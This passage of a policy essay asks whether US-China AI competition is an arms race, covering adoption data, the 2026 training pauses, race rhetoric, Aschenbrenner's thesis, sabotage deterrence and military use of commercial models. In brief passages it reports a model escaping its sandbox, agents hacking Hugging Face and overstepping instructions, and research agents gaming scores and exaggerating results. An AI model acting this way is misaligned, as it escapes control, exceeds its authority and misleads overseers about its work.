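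This took decades, which suggests that a lead of a few months in frontier models may matter little. But America also had a large population, a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources, so it is hard to tell how much of its rise came from adoption. AGI could also be an exception to Ding's pattern, because a system that could do most engineers' work might help to install itself, and the country that had it first might then adopt it faster. CNAS doubts that this would happen automatically, because a country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

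Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, both former Pentagon officials, describe five separate races in AI. A country could lead in one and trail in another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) imagines the United States having the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories, schools and hospitals. It would then be unclear what leading in AI meant.

People who take Ding's side sometimes assume that China is winning at adoption. The evidence is mixed, as CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* shows by comparing surveys from the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies.)

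| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, 2025) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. SAS found many more Chinese organisations using generative AI, but American ones were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. Even on Microsoft's estimate, China has more AI users in total because its population is so large. Its lead in factory robots is very large, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. American companies have an advantage in cloud computing, which makes new software easier to install and update. Horowitz's worry that China might benefit faster from American inventions is therefore reasonable,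 but these figures don't show that this has happened.

### The training pauses of 2026

If a company believed that any delay would hand victory to China, it would be very reluctant to stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their most advanced work in 2026.

OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped training its newest models again in September, after agents overstepped their instructions on US government websites. It expected to need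 further pauses, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. The second pause ended on October 1, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones.

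These decisions show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for China to do the same. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany both take a "naval holiday" from building battleships, but Germany refused. Anthropic acted alone, even though its American competitors could use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

But the pauses were small. Six weeks is much shorter than the lead of at most 6–12 months that Amodei thinks American companies usually have over China, and Anthropic continued its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents that might have done it more harm if it had carried on. The pauses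 therefore suggest that companies have some freedom to slow down, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if slowing down meant losing the lead.

Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, Bauschard reports. He thought a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He proposed measures to hold China back and claimed they could widen America's lead significantly over the next 3–5 years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

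The best evidence that military rivalry affects frontier AI is that Amodei gives fear of a Chinese military advantage as a reason not to stop developing it. This shows why Anthropic wants to limit a slowdown, but not that the same fear makes Amazon or Microsoft build data centres.

Others think the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. Parrack argues that the country's main advantage is compute, which would let it match Chinese research with a fraction of its resources and spend the rest on safety and security. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well. Lifland agrees that there is some room but thinks it is far too little, because making the risks very small would take many years and the American lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible,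 then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Is it harmful to call it a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. A government that believes its rival is racing may hurry its own programme, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Both may neglect safety, and people who want to cooperate may find it harder to persuade others. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was poor.

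The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests how this could happen. China's commerce ministry said the essay confirmed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. One Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that thinks of American laboratories in this way may be more likely to treat its own as military assets. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late. These dangers are plausible, but a ministry's criticism of an essay isn't evidence that China has changed its spending.

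Companies can also use talk of a race to lobby. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work under "fair use". OpenAI may well have believed this, but it also had a great deal of money at stake. Chinese critics accuse Anthropic of similar self-interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which would give it a commercial reason to want restrictions on China. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in making that case, though that doesn't make Xiao wrong about the competition.

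Hawks reply that avoiding the word "race" would not make China stop. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, as the Center for American Progress reported. A week later, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked even Amodei's more limited proposal. If the hawks are right about Chinese intentions, slowing down alone could be harmful. But Bessent was making a prediction, and the Center for American Progress thought it would be foolish not to use talks to find out whether China would cooperate.

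A phrase can be harmful and still be accurate. In 1909 British newspapers and politicians took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait" to demand more battleships. The campaign probably made the naval race worse, but Britain and Germany really were in one. Similarly, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't show that "arms race" is the wrong description of frontier AI. If race talk persuaded both governments to pay for rival AGI programmes through their armed forces, the description would become more accurate. The hawks' argument has the same limitation, because Amazon's spending on data centres would not be military spending even if it were dangerous for the United States to fall behind.

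## Have the two competitions become one?

The competitions over military AI and frontier models now share companies, chips and sometimes models, but they are still separate. The best argument that they are one competition depends on AI improving itself very quickly, so that a lead in commercial models becomes a lead in weapons. AI began to speed up AI research in 2026, but not by nearly enough to support that argument.

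### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. It has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do the work of AI researchers, and a company runs millions of copies of it.
2. The copies improve AI much faster than people could, so the leader pulls ahead and soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
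3. Superintelligence speeds up weapons research too, so a lead of a few years, or even months, becomes decisive military superiority.
4. The race to AGI is therefore a military race, and the United States must win it.

For the first two steps, the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that the chips of the late 2020s could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who might make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less. Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers also need compute for experiments, so a million times more research effort might speed up progress only about tenfold. He guesses that this speedup will arrive by 2028.

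Aschenbrenner's model for the third step is the Gulf War of 1991, described in his chapter *the free world must prevail*. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20–30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

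The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it appears from these numbers. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone could not explain the result. In his account, Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes, such as failing to prepare their positions properly, which made the coalition's weapons unusually effective. A better-trained army might have lost less badly to the same technology.

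### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence for the first step comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

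Agents are also getting better at ordinary research work. In October, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

AI agents are much worse at having and testing new ideas than at engineering. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes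 two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

If AI did 70 percent of a researcher's job instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 3.3 times faster. Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration would require AI to do at least 90 percent of the job. METR's central estimate of a doubling is therefore consistent with AI that is very useful but still depends on people for the hardest parts.

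The acceleration could itself accelerate. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has. She calculates that a naive extrapolation would produce superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

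Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. A projection from benchmarks implies that the best models could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 percent reliability by September, but Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data implies about 12 minutes. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, which would make its agents look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

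### How fast could a lead grow?

The second step also requires the follower to stay slow. Suppose an American company starts six months ahead of a Chinese one and improves its models twice as fast. After a year, the Chinese company would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the American company's position. That lead is much bigger, but still far from the 20–30-year lead in the Gulf War. If military technology advanced at the same rates, a 20-year lead would take almost 20 years to build. If the leader were ten times as fast as the follower, it would take a little over two years.

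Chinese companies would probably speed up too. They can use AI agents in their own research, and they already train models on the outputs of American ones. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could easily steal the most important algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. His second step is partly a recommendation, because the lead he describes would last only if the United States protected it.

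### From better models to better weapons

The third step is the least certain. An army with a design for a better missile still has to test it, manufacture it and learn to use it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate factories, but that is a further technical achievement, with physical delays that don't affect research on a computer.

CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically turn into power, and thinks that converting it might sometimes be unworkable. It identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects that follow from the others. Only one is directly military, and loss of control could hurt the first country to build AGI.

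Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, makes a similar point about armed forces in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). He compares a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Scharre and Horowitz take the same view of adoption. But AGI might help militaries adopt it, by rewriting old software or training staff, so the delay could be shorter than it was for earlier technologies.

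Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of Aschenbrenner's claim. He thinks a country with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival before the rival fired, by finding even its quietest submarines and sending tiny drones to sabotage its missiles. Pruet and colleagues imagine a milder version, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment.

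James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees in the collection from Perry World House. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, and could never rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If Fearon is right, even an enormous lead in AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. His argument seems strong for the next several years, though less so against technologies nobody has yet imagined.

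RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, treats AGI as a separate security problem without assuming that Aschenbrenner is right. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five possibilities:

- AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that give one country a decisive advantage.
- It might shift power between countries more gradually, for example through their economies.
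- It might help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems might act as agents in their own right, outside human control.
- The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, whether or not anyone achieves it.

Aschenbrenner discusses most of the dangers on Mitre and Predd's list but centres his strategy on the first, a wonder weapon. A government that is unsure which danger it faces has reason to be more careful, because rushing to build such a weapon could make it easier to lose control of an AI system and could frighten a rival into attacking. The list supports planning for a military surprise, but not treating the whole competition as a race for a wonder weapon.

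### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might stop the leader before it achieves AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state would see a rival's bid for dominance as a threat to its own survival, because the bid might succeed or the rival might lose control of its AI. The threatened state could sabotage the project by hacking it, cutting its power or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would dare to make a bid. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

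MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to attack a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. A state would therefore have to detect the project in time, and critics doubt that it could. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is running a chatbot or automating AI research, so a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. It could also miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which might need no new building.

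Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are hard to hide because they need huge data centres and many employees, and because spies can get into company networks. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching for fully automated AI research, a more definite warning sign than "superintelligence". But METR's work shows that even this would be hard to measure. After 11 weeks with a company's cooperation, METR's estimates still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Spies might see the data that Anthropic redacted, but they would still have to interpret it.

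The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Bombing an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks and prompt its owner to work faster. Covert attacks are also hard to trace. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the Perry World House collection that this weakens any threat to punish the attacker.

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that states could start with limited cyberattacks, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. It presents the threat of sabotage partly as a reason to negotiate. These measures could reduce the danger, but they depend on leaders interpreting each other correctly in a crisis. Mueller also warns that a leader might attack after wrongly concluding that a rival was close to disarming their country.

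MAIM would make frontier AI a military matter even if AGI never produced a weapon, because data centres would become targets. But it would not necessarily create an arms race, since a state could deter its rival with hackers and missiles it already had, without spending abnormally fast.

### The PLA's use of commercial models

Armed forces can use frontier companies' work before AGI exists. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025. Private companies won most of the contracts. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. Another unit wanted a cyber training range that could connect to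 DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". A third wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and "psychological attack".

These are requests, so they don't show that the systems work or that soldiers use them. PLA researchers also have doubts about the models. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought R1, one of DeepSeek's larger models, was too big for small autonomous vehicles, and in some tests DeepSeek models produced overly aggressive target assignments. The Jamestown Foundation describes the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek as still at an early stage.

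The requests are still good evidence that a model released for programmers and office workers can become part of a military system. They also show that a frontier company's intentions don't determine whether a military uses its models, since the PLA can download an openly released model without asking its developer.

### American companies and the Pentagon

American companies have moved more openly towards defence work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

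Anthropic's contract led to the most serious dispute so far. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were split.

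The dispute shows that the Pentagon considers frontier models important enough to fight over. Hegseth had even threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. But Anthropic could afford to refuse, because the contract was worth at most $200 million and the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. A traditional arms manufacturer could not afford to refuse its main military customer.

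Frontier models can also produce knowledge of military value when nobody set out to build a weapon. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

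A government in an arms race might want such research to go faster, but it would also want to keep the results from its rival. The reported request is therefore consistent with military competition, although an agency worried about criminals breaking into banks might have asked for the same thing. The request is much better evidence that frontier research can affect national security than that rivalry with China is driving the research.

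### Chip export controls

American controls on chip sales to China depend on this link between commercial and military AI. The United States introduced broad restrictions in October 2022, partly to limit the PLA's use of advanced computing. If the PLA built its own models on its own chips, restricting Alibaba's supply would do little to slow it.

McFaul and Bresnick, who work at CSET, argue that US export controls on chips can slow the PLA in two ways. Chinese companies, not the government, build the country's most capable models, and they trained many of them on American-designed chips, so fewer chips should mean weaker models for the PLA to adopt. The controls can also keep the PLA from getting the chips directly, which it has tried to do. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to study radar and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Qwen models. The United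 States does not allow Nvidia to sell H100s to China. Another unit wanted cloud access to older Nvidia chips.

The first route is more important. Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers, and export controls are unlikely to stop every shipment that small. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which are much harder to smuggle. But controls cannot take back the models that Chinese companies have already released. A slightly better model also would not fix the poor data and unreliable networks that worry Chinese defence experts.

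Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports him. Many PLA requests require domestic technology, and one of the largest private suppliers of the PLA's DeepSeek systems mainly uses Huawei chips. However, CSET found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests show that the PLA is interested in such chips, though it might still manage without them.

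McFaul and Bresnick admit that their documents don't let them measure how much the PLA uses American chips. A request for chips may fail, and one large secret purchase could matter more than a hundred public ones. The case for controls therefore rests mostly on a reasonable inference about how commercial models reach the PLA, not on a measured military effect.

Washington has not consistently treated chips as weapons. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are more powerful than H100s. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, lists looser export controls among the ways governments have departed from his expectations. A government that believed his third step would be very unlikely to allow such a sale.

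### Militarily relevant, but not an arms race

Shared models make the frontier competition militarily relevant, but not an arms race in Wallace's sense, because armed forces pay for very little of it and the rivalry between them explains little of its growth. The four Pentagon contracts were worth at most $800 million in total, about 0.1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend this year.

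If Aschenbrenner were right, a commercial data centre could produce military superiority whoever had paid for it. Wallace's definition could then miss the most dangerous build-up in the world, because it would not show up in defence spending. That would be a good reason to worry about frontier AI, and perhaps to broaden the definition. But companies would still be building the data centres mainly for profit, so the competition would fail the rivalry test unless governments took over the programmes or began paying for them out of fear of each other.

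The overlap between civilian and military AI makes a security dilemma more likely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that the two are often functionally identical, so inspectors could verify a limit on one only by looking deep into a rival's economy and armed forces. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This might work for a drone's control system, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose model that an officer can download and use like anyone else.
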